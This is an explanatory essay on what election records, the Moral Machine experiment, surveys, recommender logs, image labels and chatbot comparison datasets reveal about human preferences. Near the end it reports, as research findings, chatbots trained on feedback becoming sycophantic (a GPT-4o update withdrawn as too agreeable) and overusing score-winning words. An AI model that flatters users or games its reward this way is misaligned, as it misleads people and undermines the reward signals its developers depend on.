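Cast vote records leave out people who didn't vote, about a third of eligible Americans in 2020. People who vote may also leave some contests blank. A blank can mean that the voter didn't care, knew nothing about the candidates or disliked all of them, or that the machine couldn't read her mark, so treating blanks as indifference would be a mistake. Dropping them would also be a mistake, because people who skip a contest may have different views from those who don't.

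Secret ballots make votes more honest because voters have little reason to pick what would impress other people. Secrecy also makes votes less useful, because nobody can link a voter's ballot to her previous one or ask her to explain it. Even anonymous records can reveal how someone voted. If only three people in a precinct had a particular version of the ballot and all three voted for the same candidate, anyone with the public list of who voted would know how they voted. Kuriwaki and colleagues found that up to 5,391 of about 166.7 million recorded choices could be revealed this way, and merged small precincts to prevent it.

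Voters also choose from a fixed set of candidates, each of whom combines policies, party and personality. Everyone in a presidential election sees the same main candidates, so no number of presidential votes would show which of these qualities people wanted. Cast vote records help a little because they link a voter's choices for different offices. In battleground states, 1.9% of people who otherwise voted solidly Republican chose Joe Biden for president, and 1.2% of those who otherwise voted solidly Democratic chose Donald Trump. Those voters were probably responding to something other than party. For everyone else, the four or so choices on an average ballot may reflect a single choice of party.

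Polis, an online tool for public consultations, lets participants write the statements that others vote on, so the options are not fixed in advance. People can agree with a statement, disagree or pass, and they need not respond to every one. PrefLib has 20 Polis polls, under a licence that requires only credit to the source.

### Thirteen crashes per session

Researchers have to vary the features of an option separately to find out which ones people care about. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) did this with a website that went online in June 2016. Visitors saw pictures of a driverless car whose brakes had failed. The car would kill one group if it stayed on course and another if it swerved, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. The website collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

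A session had 13 dilemmas, 12 of them drawn from about 26 million possibilities. Two of those 12 focused on each of six attributes: species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status. The website also randomized which group would survive if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. These nine factors varied independently enough for Awad and colleagues to estimate the effect of each.

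They measured each effect as a difference between two probabilities. For age, it is

$$\Delta P = P(\text{spared} \mid \text{young}) - P(\text{spared} \mid \text{old}),$$

averaged over the other attributes. The estimate was 0.49. When a young group faces an old one, exactly one of them survives, so the two probabilities add up to 1 and must be about 74.5% and 25.5%. So one of the strongest preferences in the data still left a quarter of decisions going the other way.

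The other two strong preferences were for sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer. Players had weaker preferences for sparing women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people. About 490,000 players filled in a survey about themselves. Their age, education, sex, income, politics and religion made little difference to their choices, and no group that Awad and colleagues compared reversed any of the nine preferences.

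Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 players into three clusters by the similarity of their answers. Players in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, had a much weaker preference for sparing the young. Players in the Southern cluster, which includes Latin America and France, had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and a stronger preference for sparing women and fit people. Players from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers.

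With this many decisions, random error in the worldwide averages is negligible. The data are much less informative about individuals, because a player who completed one session saw only two dilemmas focused on age. In 2018, Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues nevertheless used data from 1.3 million players to fit a model of each player's choices, then combined the models into a system that decides by a kind of vote. Combining the models would not remove any errors they have in common.

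### Do the answers show what people want from cars?

Players had to pick one of the two groups, even if they thought a car should treat everyone alike. In 2020, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported that when people could also answer that the car should treat both groups equally, most chose that answer for groups that differed in personal features such as sex and social status. A forced choice can make a faint preference look strong, because someone who would rather toss a coin still has to pick a group and may use whatever difference she can see.

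The partial answer in Awad and colleagues' paper is that players could follow a simple rule, such as always staying on course. The website randomized which group this would kill, so a player who followed that rule would spare the young half the time and pull the age effect towards zero. Players could therefore express impartiality, but they had to think of such a rule and stick to it through 13 pictures of children and pensioners. I find Bigman and Gray's result more convincing evidence of what rule people would accept for all cars, because they asked about that directly.

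The players had also chosen to visit the site. Awad and colleagues accept that this sample may not match any country's population and that policymakers shouldn't treat the results as the final word. In its defence, they point out that countries with similar cultures gave similar answers. Across 72 countries, cultural distance from the United States had a correlation of 0.49 with the difference in Moral Machine answers. This is good evidence that the answers reflect real differences between countries, but it doesn't show that the estimated *size* of each preference is right. If players everywhere were more willing than their neighbours to sacrifice the old, every country's estimate of that willingness would be too high, and the correlation could stay the same.

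The players' choices had no consequences for them or anyone else, so the data record stated preferences. These can differ from what people would choose for themselves. In surveys reported in 2016 by three members of the team, people approved of cars that sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, and wanted others to buy them, but preferred to ride in a car that protects its passengers. The Moral Machine also ended each session with a summary of the player's choices to share with friends, so some people may have been playing for an amusing result.

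Another objection is that a real car can't tell an executive from a homeless person, or know for certain who will die. Awad and colleagues agree that the certainty is unrealistic and say they needed it to keep the study manageable. The objection matters a lot for programming a car but less for learning what people value, since people can have views on facts that no sensor detects. But how people choose between two certain deaths may be a poor guide to how they would share out small risks, which are what a car's designers mostly deal with.

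Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a comparable number of people. In 2025, Ahmad and Takemoto put the dilemmas to about 50 language models and compared the models' answers with the human ones, but this doesn't test whether the human results would replicate.

### Asking about values directly

The World Values Survey, which began in 1981, chooses whom to interview, unlike a website that anyone can visit. Its seventh round, from 2017 to 2022, interviewed nearly 100,000 people in more than 60 countries, using samples meant to represent each country's adults. The questions cover family, religion, politics and whether acts such as dodging a fare can ever be justified. The data are free for non-commercial research. Each round interviews new people, so researchers can track changes in a country's values but not in any one person's.

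A good sample corrects a bias that reweighting the Moral Machine's players might not. Suppose 80% of players are men, and 80% of the men but only 60% of the women would spare the young. Then 76% of all players would spare the young, and giving men and women equal weight lowers that to 70%. But if women who would never visit such a site mostly disagree with those who do, reweighting the players won't reveal this. A survey that picks people at random can reach those women, if they agree to answer.

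Even with better sampling, respondents face no consequences for their answers and may tell an interviewer what sounds respectable. A 7 out of 10 may also mean something different in Japan than in Brazil. Many questions don't force a trade-off, so someone can say that family and work are both very important in her life without showing which she would put first if they conflicted.

Some questions do force a trade-off. The survey asks whether protecting the environment should come before economic growth, even if some jobs are lost. In participatory budgeting, residents make a similar choice on a smaller scale with real money, since a city that plants trees has less to spend on roads. Neither source has enough data on any one person to model her values, and both are more useful for finding out how a population divides. To test how far people's stated values guide their votes, a researcher could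 ask residents the survey's questions just before they fill in a knapsack ballot, link the answers to the ballots with their permission, and check whether those who put the environment first also vote to fund trees.

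## What do clicks, ratings and purchases show?

An election or survey collects only a few answers from each person. Websites can record thousands of choices per person, mostly from people picking a film, news story or hotel for themselves, which is why Ozzie Gooen pointed Armstrong towards them. But websites also decide what people see, and most public logs don't record which options people were shown.

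### Five public logs

GroupLens' *MovieLens 32M* (2024) contains film ratings from MovieLens, a recommendation site run by researchers at the University of Minnesota. Netflix published its subscribers' ratings for its 2006 contest. The McAuley Lab at the University of California, San Diego, collected Amazon product reviews. Hugging Face's *MIND* is a copy of a log of clicks on Microsoft's news site. The travel company Expedia released a log of hotel searches for a 2013 contest.

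| Log | Records | People | Options shown but not taken? | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 32M | 32.0 million film ratings, 1995–2023 | 200,948 | No | Any research use |
| Netflix Prize | 100.5 million film ratings | 480,189 | No | Unofficial copies with no stated licence |
| Amazon Reviews 2023 | 571.5 million reviews, 1996–2023 | 54.5 million | No | Open download, but no licence |
| MIND | Over 15 million lists of news stories, 2019 | 1 million | Yes, but not their order | Non-commercial research |
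| Expedia | About 400,000 hotel searches, 2012–2013 | Not linked between searches | Yes, with their order | Contest rules |

MovieLens has many ratings per person, with an average of 159 and a minimum of 20. GroupLens releases the user, film, rating and time, but not which other films the site showed the user, so someone who has rated no horror films may hate horror or may never have come across any. People also mostly rate films they chose to watch, and they choose films they expect to like. In 2007, Benjamin Marlin and colleagues reported that users of a Yahoo music service gave far more low ratings to randomly picked songs than to songs they had picked themselves. A model trained on ratings of self-chosen films will therefore tend to overestimate how much people would enjoy the films they avoid.

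The Netflix ratings have the same gap, and their legal status is doubtful. RecSysWiki's *Netflix Prize* describes them as available to registered contestants, and Netflix cancelled its second contest after the privacy lawsuit. Copies still circulate, including one listed as Netflix (2009) whose licence field is blank. MovieLens is safer for most purposes.

The Amazon collection is the largest, but it averages only about ten reviews per person. It marks whether the reviewer bought the product on Amazon. It gives the product's price on the day the data was collected, which may be decades after the purchase, so it is a poor source for measuring how much people care about price. In *Dataset License*, binga asked which licence applied, and the maintainers replied that they were in no position to assign one and had shared the data mainly for research.

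MIND comes closer to recording people's choice sets. Microsoft sampled a million people who had clicked on at least five stories in six weeks of autumn 2019. Each entry lists the stories on a page, which of them the person clicked, and the stories she had clicked before. But Microsoft shuffled the stories in each entry, so researchers can't tell how far down the page a story was. Someone who didn't click a story may never have scrolled down to it.

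Expedia's log gives each hotel's price and position on the page, and whether the person clicked on it or booked it. It leaves out searches in which the person clicked on nothing. The log is especially useful because Expedia put the hotels in random order for about 30% of the searches.

### Clicks depend on what people see

Position bias can make a worse item look better. A simple model treats a click as two steps, in which a person first sees the item and then decides whether she wants it:

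$$P(\text{click}) = P(\text{seen}) \times P(\text{click} \mid \text{seen}).$$

The model assumes that the first probability depends only on the slot and the second only on the item. Suppose 8% of visitors click on item A, in a slot that 80% of them see, and 4% click on item B, in a slot that 20% see. Dividing clicks by the chance of being seen gives

$$\frac{0.08}{0.80} = 10\% \text{ for A} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{0.04}{0.20} = 20\% \text{ for B}.$$

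Item A gets twice as many clicks as item B, but people who see B are twice as likely to click on it. Dividing each item's clicks by the share of visitors who see it corrects for this difference in exposure, but dividing by a small number also magnifies random error. With 1,000 visitors, the standard error of the corrected click rate is about 1 percentage point for A and 3 for B. If nobody ever sees a slot, no correction can recover the appeal of the item in it.

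The share of people who see each slot is hard to estimate from clicks, because a website usually puts its best items at the top. Suppose 80% of people see the top item and 20% see the lower one. Of the people who see each item, 10% click on the top one and 5% click on the lower one. The click rates are then 8% and 1%. A researcher who assumed that the items were equally good would conclude that people see the top slot eight times as often as the lower one, when they see it four times as often.

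Showing the items in random order solves this. If every item is equally likely to appear in either slot, the items in the two slots are equally good on average, so any lasting difference in clicks must come from the slots. We can learn only the ratio between the slots' chances of being seen, because if every item were twice as appealing to those who saw it, chances of 40% and 10% would produce the same clicks as chances of 80% and 20% do now. We can still rank the items, as with Alice's consistency parameter.

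In 2018, Raluca Ursu used Expedia searches with randomly ordered results to measure how a hotel's position affects people's choices. People clicked more often on hotels nearer the top, but once they had clicked on a hotel, its position made no difference to whether they booked it. So the order affected which hotels people considered but apparently not how much they liked them, which fits the two-step model well.

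The model fits less well when people take a result's rank as a sign of its quality. In an eye-tracking study published in 2005, Thorsten Joachims and colleagues secretly swapped the first two results of Google searches. Participants looked at the top two results about equally often but clicked more on whichever came first. They seem to have trusted Google's ranking, and dividing clicks by the chance that a result was seen can't correct for that.

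### When a recommender picks the options

Most large websites use a recommender system, a program that picks items for each person based on past behaviour. This creates a feedback loop, because the recommender learns from choices among options it selected.

Suppose a news site shows each of two articles to 20 readers. Readers like the articles equally, and in the long run 10% would click on each. By luck, three people click on A and one clicks on B, so the recommender shows only A from then on. A's measured click rate settles at 10%, while B's stays at 5% because nobody sees it again. The log ends up with thousands of clicks on A and one on B, which looks like overwhelming evidence that readers prefer A, even though they like both equally.

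More readers won't correct the mistake unless the site shows B again, for example by sometimes picking an article at random. If the site also records the probability of picking each article, a researcher can divide by that probability, as with the chance of being seen. Neither MovieLens nor MIND includes these probabilities.

A related problem is that the usual test of a recommender favors popular films. The test hides some of a person's past ratings and checks whether the program recommends those films, which are more likely to be popular ones because people rate popular films more often (Smucker and Chamani, 2025). Smucker and Chamani instead asked MovieLens users which recommended films they would be interested in watching. Simply recommending the most popular films was among the worst methods by that measure, but about average in the usual test.

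Recommenders can also change the people they learn from. Germain Gauthier and colleagues reported in 2026 on an experiment with nearly 5,000 users of X, formerly Twitter. The site's ranked feed led people to follow more accounts run by conservative activists, and they kept following them after switching the ranking off. The list of accounts a person follows is therefore partly a result of earlier recommendations, even though it looks like a deliberate choice.

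### Does engagement show what people want?

Social media companies often rank posts by predicted engagement, meaning how likely a person is to click, reply, share or keep watching. This treats engagement as a revealed preference. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares this to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it. The guest may have loved the chips or may be hoping the host will take the bowl away. The host could be more confident about refilling a bowl of salad.

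Their model splits each person into two decision-makers. "System 2" thinks ahead, and the model counts its preferences as what the person really wants. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it. After each item, system 2 still wants more with probability $q$. With probability $p$, the item also hooks system 1, and the person goes on to the next one whatever system 2 wants. An item is worth $\bar v$ on average while system 2 is interested and nothing afterwards, and the time it takes is always worth $W$. If the person visits the site at all, the expected number of items and the expected net benefit are

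$$\text{items} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{benefit} = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

In each formula, the first fraction covers the items that system 2 wanted and the second covers the extra ones. With $\bar v = 3$ and $W = 1$, some possible results are:

| Lasting interest ($q$) | Impulsive pull ($p$) | Items per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
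| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |

When a site raises its average visit from two items to five, the benefit to the person may have more than doubled or mostly disappeared, and visit length is the same either way. If the impulsive pull rises above 0.8, visiting does the person more harm than good, and the person's deliberate choice (system 2) is to stop opening the site. The company would see engagement climb steadily until the person suddenly quit.

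Engagement can mislead even when nobody is impulsive. A long series of instructional videos keeps people watching longer than one short video that answers their question, but serves them worse. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, the most engaging content falls short of the most beneficial content only if it has more impulsive pull or holds people's interest for longer with items of lower value. They also show that maximizing engagement is nearly harmless if no content has much impulsive pull and all of it is about equally valuable per item.

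Favoring system 2's preferences over system 1's is a normative assumption, but the model is still useful for deciding what data to collect. In the model, system 2 decides whether to open the site, so return visits are better evidence of its preferences than long visits. A company could also ask people after each visit how satisfied they were. If satisfaction rises with visit length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to stop consuming.

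### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compares engagement-based ranking with what users said they wanted to see. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the tweets in random order, so that position would not favour either feed, and asked the user about each tweet whether they wanted to see others like it.

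Participants preferred the engagement-ranked tweets by only 0.06 standard deviations, and among political tweets they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18. The ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement-based ranking, so for political tweets, time spent and stated preferences favour different rankings.

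The result is about two ways of ranking, so it doesn't measure how well a person's clicks predict her answers. The participants came from a site for paid online work and were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The ranking algorithm also influences the chronological feed, since people tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets, out of about 20, that she most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-ranked feed, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds. When a person wanted several tweets equally, choosing the less hostile ones greatly reduced the hostility without giving her more tweets from her own side. But that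 rule adds a goal chosen by the designers to what users said they wanted.

There are also reasons to trust the behaviour. A survey participant gives up nothing by rejecting an angry tweet, and she may like to think of herself as someone who doesn't enjoy such things. Someone who saves documentaries for later but watches a comedy every night may be failing to live up to her ideals, or she may need a comedy after work. Sites can also record the behaviour of everyone who uses them, while few people answer surveys.

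The more thought goes into a behaviour, the more we should trust it as evidence of what people want. Renewing a subscription or searching for a particular film is less likely to be an impulse than lingering on an infuriating tweet. Twitter's ranking in April 2023 counted lingering for two minutes as engagement. Kleinberg and colleagues also cite experiments in which people who gave up social media seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier. This is evidence against using time spent on a site to measure its value to people.

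### Routes on Google Maps

People rarely choose a route home on impulse, so travel records suit inverse reinforcement learning better than tweets do. Rawat and Rust describe *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) as the largest such study they know of. It represents the world's roads as 200 million states, one for each stretch of road, with turns as the actions. The method uses the routes people took to infer a negative reward for each stretch, based on features such as travel time, distance, speed limit and surface.

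The planner assumes that a traveller considers every possible path for the next ten stretches, following the softmax rule, and then takes the best route from there to her destination. It predicted routes slightly better than applying the softmax rule to the whole trip, and training was 70% faster.

For driving trips worldwide, the recommended route matched the driver's exactly in 49.6% of cases, compared with 42.8% when engineers had tuned the route scoring by hand. This is the 16% improvement that Rawat and Rust quote. The 24% improvement is for mopeds and other two-wheelers, in tests covering nine cities.

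Much of the gain came from giving every stretch of road its own adjustable reward, for a total of 360 million parameters. In the nine cities, the method matched 45.5% of drives using general features alone and 49.3% using separate rewards. Part of this improvement reflects better knowledge of the roads, rather than new information about what drivers want. In Nottingham, for example, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the method corrected the mistake by learning a large reward for driving through the gate.

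The trips also came from people using the app's navigation, many of whom presumably followed its suggestions, so their routes are partly Google's earlier recommendations. Barnes and colleagues removed poor-quality trips but accept that the method will still learn some rewards that don't reflect travellers' preferences. Outside researchers can't investigate this because privacy rules prevent Google from releasing the data.

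The fixed limit of ten stretches is a simplification too, since people look further ahead in some situations than in others. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, let the planning distance vary with the situation. They tested this on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars in a driving game. Their method predicted the next action with 65% accuracy in the first task and 72% in the second, compared with 55% and 63% for a standard method. The inferred reward was consistent with the standard method's, so varying the planning distance improved the predictions without much changing the estimate of what people wanted.

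### Dating

Max Daniel's list for Armstrong also included dating sites. In 2010, Günter Hitsch, Ali Hortaçsu and Dan Ariely used one site's log to infer what several thousand American users wanted in a partner. The log recorded which profiles users viewed and which of those people they then wrote to, so it also showed whom they passed over. The researchers found little sign that users avoided writing to people who seemed likely to turn them down, which would have obscured their preferences. Such logs are rarely public, and some that are should not be. In 2016, a Danish student and his collaborators published data on nearly 70,000 OkCupid users without permission. A better public source comes from speed-dating events at Columbia University, where about 550 students had a series of four-minute dates and decided after each one whether they wanted to meet again. The organizers chose who met whom.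 The students also said beforehand what they were looking for, so researchers can compare their stated preferences with their choices.

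## What do labels and comparisons of AI answers show?

Jan Brauner's example of a labelled dataset that records human choices was ImageNet, a collection of more than a million pictures. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) explains that ImageNet's creators typed a category such as "whippet" into search engines, so every picture had a proposed label before anyone checked it. Paid workers then looked at a grid of pictures and selected those that contained a whippet. They could only say yes or no to each picture, and they didn't know what the other categories were. Nobody chose one of 1,000 labels for each picture, which is how Brauner thought the labelling worked.

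The ImageNet workers never saw the other 999 labels, so treating all 1,000 as the choice set would wrongly imply that they had rejected the rest. Tsipras and colleagues checked 10,000 of the pictures and found that 2,156 contained objects from more than one category. For 650 of those, most of the people they asked said that the main object was not the one named by the ImageNet label. For example, a picture labelled "pickelhaube" (a spiked helmet) might mostly show a military uniform.

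Even with the right choice set, we can learn little from such labels about what the workers want. A worker who selects a whippet has recognised the dog and followed her instructions. A later relabelling project, *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), told people to answer "yes" if they were 95% sure that a label fitted, "no" if they were 95% sure that it didn't, and "maybe" otherwise. In Laidlaw and Russell's medical example, we could infer how the doctor weighed two kinds of mistake from her threshold for treating a patient. Here we can't infer the worker's own priorities from the threshold, because the instructions set it. As with chess, we already know what people were trying to do, so the labels are better for studying their mistakes than their preferences.

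### When a majority vote helps

Suppose three people label a picture, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are, which has a probability of

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896.$$

So the vote of three people is right 89.6% of the time, and with five people it would be right 94.2% of the time. The gain disappears if everyone makes the same mistakes. For example, ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, and if three people all confuse the same two breeds, their vote is no more accurate than one person's answer.

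Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to a question, 40% prefer answer B, and nobody is mistaken. A majority of three people picks A 64.8% of the time, and a majority of 101 people picks it about 98% of the time. Adding people makes the recorded labels look more unanimous, although the population is as divided as before.

Recording only majority votes also exaggerates the inferred strength of the preference. With the consistency parameter set to 1, a 60:40 split corresponds to a value difference of $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. A researcher who had only the majority votes on many such pairs would infer a difference of 0.61 from groups of three and about 3.9 from groups of 101, almost ten times the correct value.

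Many tasks mix fact and taste. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between labellers, is 0 if they agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) quotes values of 0.27 for a dataset of emotions in text and 0.46 for one of hate speech. Kappa doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from carelessness and how much from differing views. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) advises researchers to decide how subjective a task is before deciding how to handle disagreement. They often can't study the disagreement afterwards, because major public preference datasets keep only one person's label or a single consensus label, as *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) points out.

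### From comparisons to a reward model

Chatbot developers ask people to compare answers and use the comparisons to train a reward model, a neural network that takes a question and an answer and outputs a score. The two-option softmax rule, with the consistency parameter set to 1, turns the scores of two answers into a prediction of which one a person will prefer.

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability the network gave to the answer the person chose. If the network scores A at 2 and B at 1, it gives A a 73% probability of being chosen. The penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if she chose B. Training then raises the score of the chosen answer and lowers the score of the other. After many comparisons, the network can score answers that nobody has compared, and the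 developers train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Only the difference between two scores affects the prediction, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a question would not change it. Comparisons therefore can't show whether a person liked both answers or hated both. The rule also assumes that odds multiply, so if people prefer A to B by 2 to 1 and B to C by 2 to 1, they should prefer A to C by 4 to 1. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) tests the rule on 1,799,991 votes from a public website and argues that the rule fails for similar AI models. One possible reason is that a small flaw is easier to spot when two answers are otherwise alike.

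### Who compared the answers?

The main public collections differ greatly in who compared the answers. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains scores from people who were paid to talk with AI models and rate their answers. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), collected for OpenAI, contains people's rankings of answers to contentious questions and the reasons they gave. Stanford Human Preferences contains comparisons derived from votes on the discussion site Reddit. On Chatbot Arena, now run by LMArena, visitors compare answers from two models whose names are hidden. The French government runs a similar site, described in *compar:IA* (2026).

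| Collection | Size | Who chose, and what they did | Can a researcher follow individuals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 8,011 conversations with 21 models | 1,500 paid people born in 75 countries; scored answers to their own questions | Yes, with a detailed profile |
| CoVal | 986 questions with four answers each | About 1,000 paid people in 19 countries; ranked answers to set questions | Yes, with basic demographics |
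| Stanford Human Preferences | About 385,000 comparisons | Reddit users; voted on comments, with no instructions from researchers | No, only vote totals |
| Arena 140K | 135,634 votes on 53 models | Website visitors; compared two answers to their own question | No, votes are anonymous |
| compar:IA | About 208,000 reactions | Website visitors; did the same, mainly in French | Organized by conversation turn, not by person |

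PRISM's participants chose their own topics, but had to include some that reflected their values and some that people in their community would disagree about. Up to four models answered, and the participant rated each answer on a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The computer stored each rating as a score from 1 to 100, which the participant never saw. Kirk and colleagues gave participants no guidelines on what makes a good answer.

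The slider shows whether someone disliked all the answers, which a simple comparison can't. But participants wrote their own questions, so when two people give different scores, a researcher often can't tell whether they disagree or just asked about different things. Participants said beforehand how much they valued qualities such as accuracy and creativity. Those stated preferences correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing an answer, though Kirk and colleagues suggest that the models used or the task design may be partly responsible.

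In CoVal, an average of about 17 people judged each question, so their disagreements are visible. Fourteen people ranked four answers to a question about whether people should stop eating beef. Seven put an even-handed list of considerations first, and five preferred an answer that stressed personal choice. One tied those two, and one chose a defence of beef as part of people's heritage. Nobody put the ethical case against eating beef first. (The six pairs in a ranking of four answers aren't independent choices, for the same reason as the pairs from story games.)

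CoVal's questions were chosen to be contentious, but participants still disagreed about whether each one had a single correct answer. In 47% of 18,384 assessments, they said the answer depended on a person's values or culture, and in 29% they said there was one correct answer.

Hitzig and colleagues recorded people's reasons by asking participants to rate criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and letting them add their own. For universal basic income, some criteria were about presenting both sides of the argument and another was about taking a clear stance. The researchers combined the criteria into a score and tested it on new answers. Participants preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time. This may be close to the best possible result, since no single score can predict more than 60% of choices on a pair that splits people 60 to 40. However, the criteria written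 in advance may have suggested reasons that participants wouldn't have thought of.

People, not AI models, wrote the comments in Stanford Human Preferences. Older comments have had more time to collect votes, so the dataset counts a comment as preferred only if it scored higher than one posted earlier. This rules out extra voting time as the reason for the higher score, but a vote can still mean that the voter found the comment useful, found it funny or agreed with it.

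Visitors to Chatbot Arena ask something, read two answers and click one of four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that they see the models' names only after voting, so they can't judge by reputation. LMArena (2025) published Arena 140K, which contains votes cast from April to July 2025 and the accompanying conversations. In September 2026, *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) still described it as the latest public release.

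The votes come with no demographic data, so the language of the question is the only sign of which group a voter belongs to, according to *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026). Different pairs of models also almost never answer the same question, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*. Researchers can therefore tell which model wins more often, but usually not how people divide over a particular pair of answers.

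Voting is optional on these sites, and many people skip it. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) describes a July 2026 release of the French data in which only about a third of the 641,277 conversation turns have a reaction. In 19% of the votes with a clear winner, the user had picked which two models to compare and might have guessed which was which.

*Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) is a smaller collection of 6,858 comparisons of websites built by AI models, 6,390 of them public. It keeps only votes by people who used the sites for one to ten minutes. These voters know whether the buttons they clicked work, whereas people who only read two confident answers may not know which is true.

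### Changing the question

A reward model can be wrong because people don't compare options in the way its formula assumes. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried to change how people compare options instead of changing the formula. Participants judged pairs of short paths taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid. Each move subtracted one point, each coin added one, and reaching the goal added 50. Participants learned these values beforehand, so the researchers knew the true reward.

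Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from the goal. On path A it drives three moves away and collects two coins, for a total of −1. On path B it drives three moves towards the goal, for a total of −3. Under the softmax rule with $\beta = 1$, someone who adds up the points on each path will pick A 88% of the time. But A leaves the vehicle nine moves from the goal and B leaves it three, so B is better by four points once the rest of the trip is included. Someone who judges how good the decisions were will pick A only 2% of the time. If she picks B and the researcher assumes that she added up the points on each path, he will conclude that she dislikes coins.

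Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to move people towards one rule or the other:

| Change | People per group | Towards adding up points | Towards judging decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the relevant totals | 39–43 | Clear effect | Clear effect |
| Teaching the rule | 10 | Clear effect | Clear effect |
| Teaching the rule, then switching to a new game | 10 | Clear effect | No effect |
| Changing the question | 9 | Small effect | No significant effect |

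The ordinary question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to add up the points, the researchers instead asked which path had "better immediate outcomes". To encourage them to judge the decisions, they asked which path reflected "better decision-making". The evidence that wording matters is weaker than the reported significance suggests, because the tests count every answer as a separate observation although each group had only nine people. In a version of the game with random events, another wording had a significant effect, but it shifted answers towards a different rule from the one the researchers intended.

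Whether such changes improve the measurement depends on what the researcher wants to measure. In this experiment the true reward was known, and rewards inferred from the altered answers were usually more accurate. In one case, though, people who had learned to add up the points followed that rule more closely, but the rewards inferred from their answers were less accurate than those from an untrained group. A close fit to the assumed rule therefore doesn't guarantee accurate rewards. For example, if a company taught people always to choose the longer answer, a model based on that rule would predict their choices perfectly but reveal nothing about what they want.

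With real preferences, changing the question can also change what it asks about. Alice may say donuts if asked which lunch would taste better, and the cafe's soup if asked which she would be glad to have eaten. CoVal's participants ranked answers once by their own values and once by what would be best for the world. One participant put the answer defending beef first in the personal ranking and last in the other. Neither ranking is a mistake, but a chatbot trained on one would behave differently from one trained on the other. A researcher has good reason to change the question if the new wording helps people report what she needs to know, but not if she only wants data that are easier to fit.

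People may also answer differently when they know what their answers are for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who believed they were training a machine sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it a norm.

### What else affects the choice

Longer answers tend to win comparisons. Chatbot Arena reported in 2024 that length affected votes more than headings, lists or bold type did, and that correcting for style changed some models' rankings. Some of this is a real preference, since a longer answer may contain more useful information. PRISM reduced the effect of length by telling models to use no more than 50 words, but that makes it a poor source for learning how long people want answers to be.

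Word choice has a small effect. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports 4,038 choices between versions of a text, one of which had more of the words that feedback training seems to encourage. People chose that version 52.4% of the time, which is a value difference of about 0.1 under the softmax rule. But a chatbot trained to maximize its score can gain that 0.1 in every answer, so even a slight preference can lead it to use these words constantly. That may then put people off. When the version with more of these words contained "nuanced", people chose it only 46.6% of the time.

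People also favour answers that agree with them. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported that an answer was more likely to be preferred if it matched the user's views, and that people sometimes chose a well-written answer that supported their mistake over a correct one. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too agreeable, and said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

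The same person may even score the same answer differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found 683 cases in which a PRISM participant scored two nearly identical exchanges. In 20% of them, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that some scores express no preference. That is plausible for a greeting, but PRISM showed several answers at once, so the same reply may have looked better or worse depending on the others.

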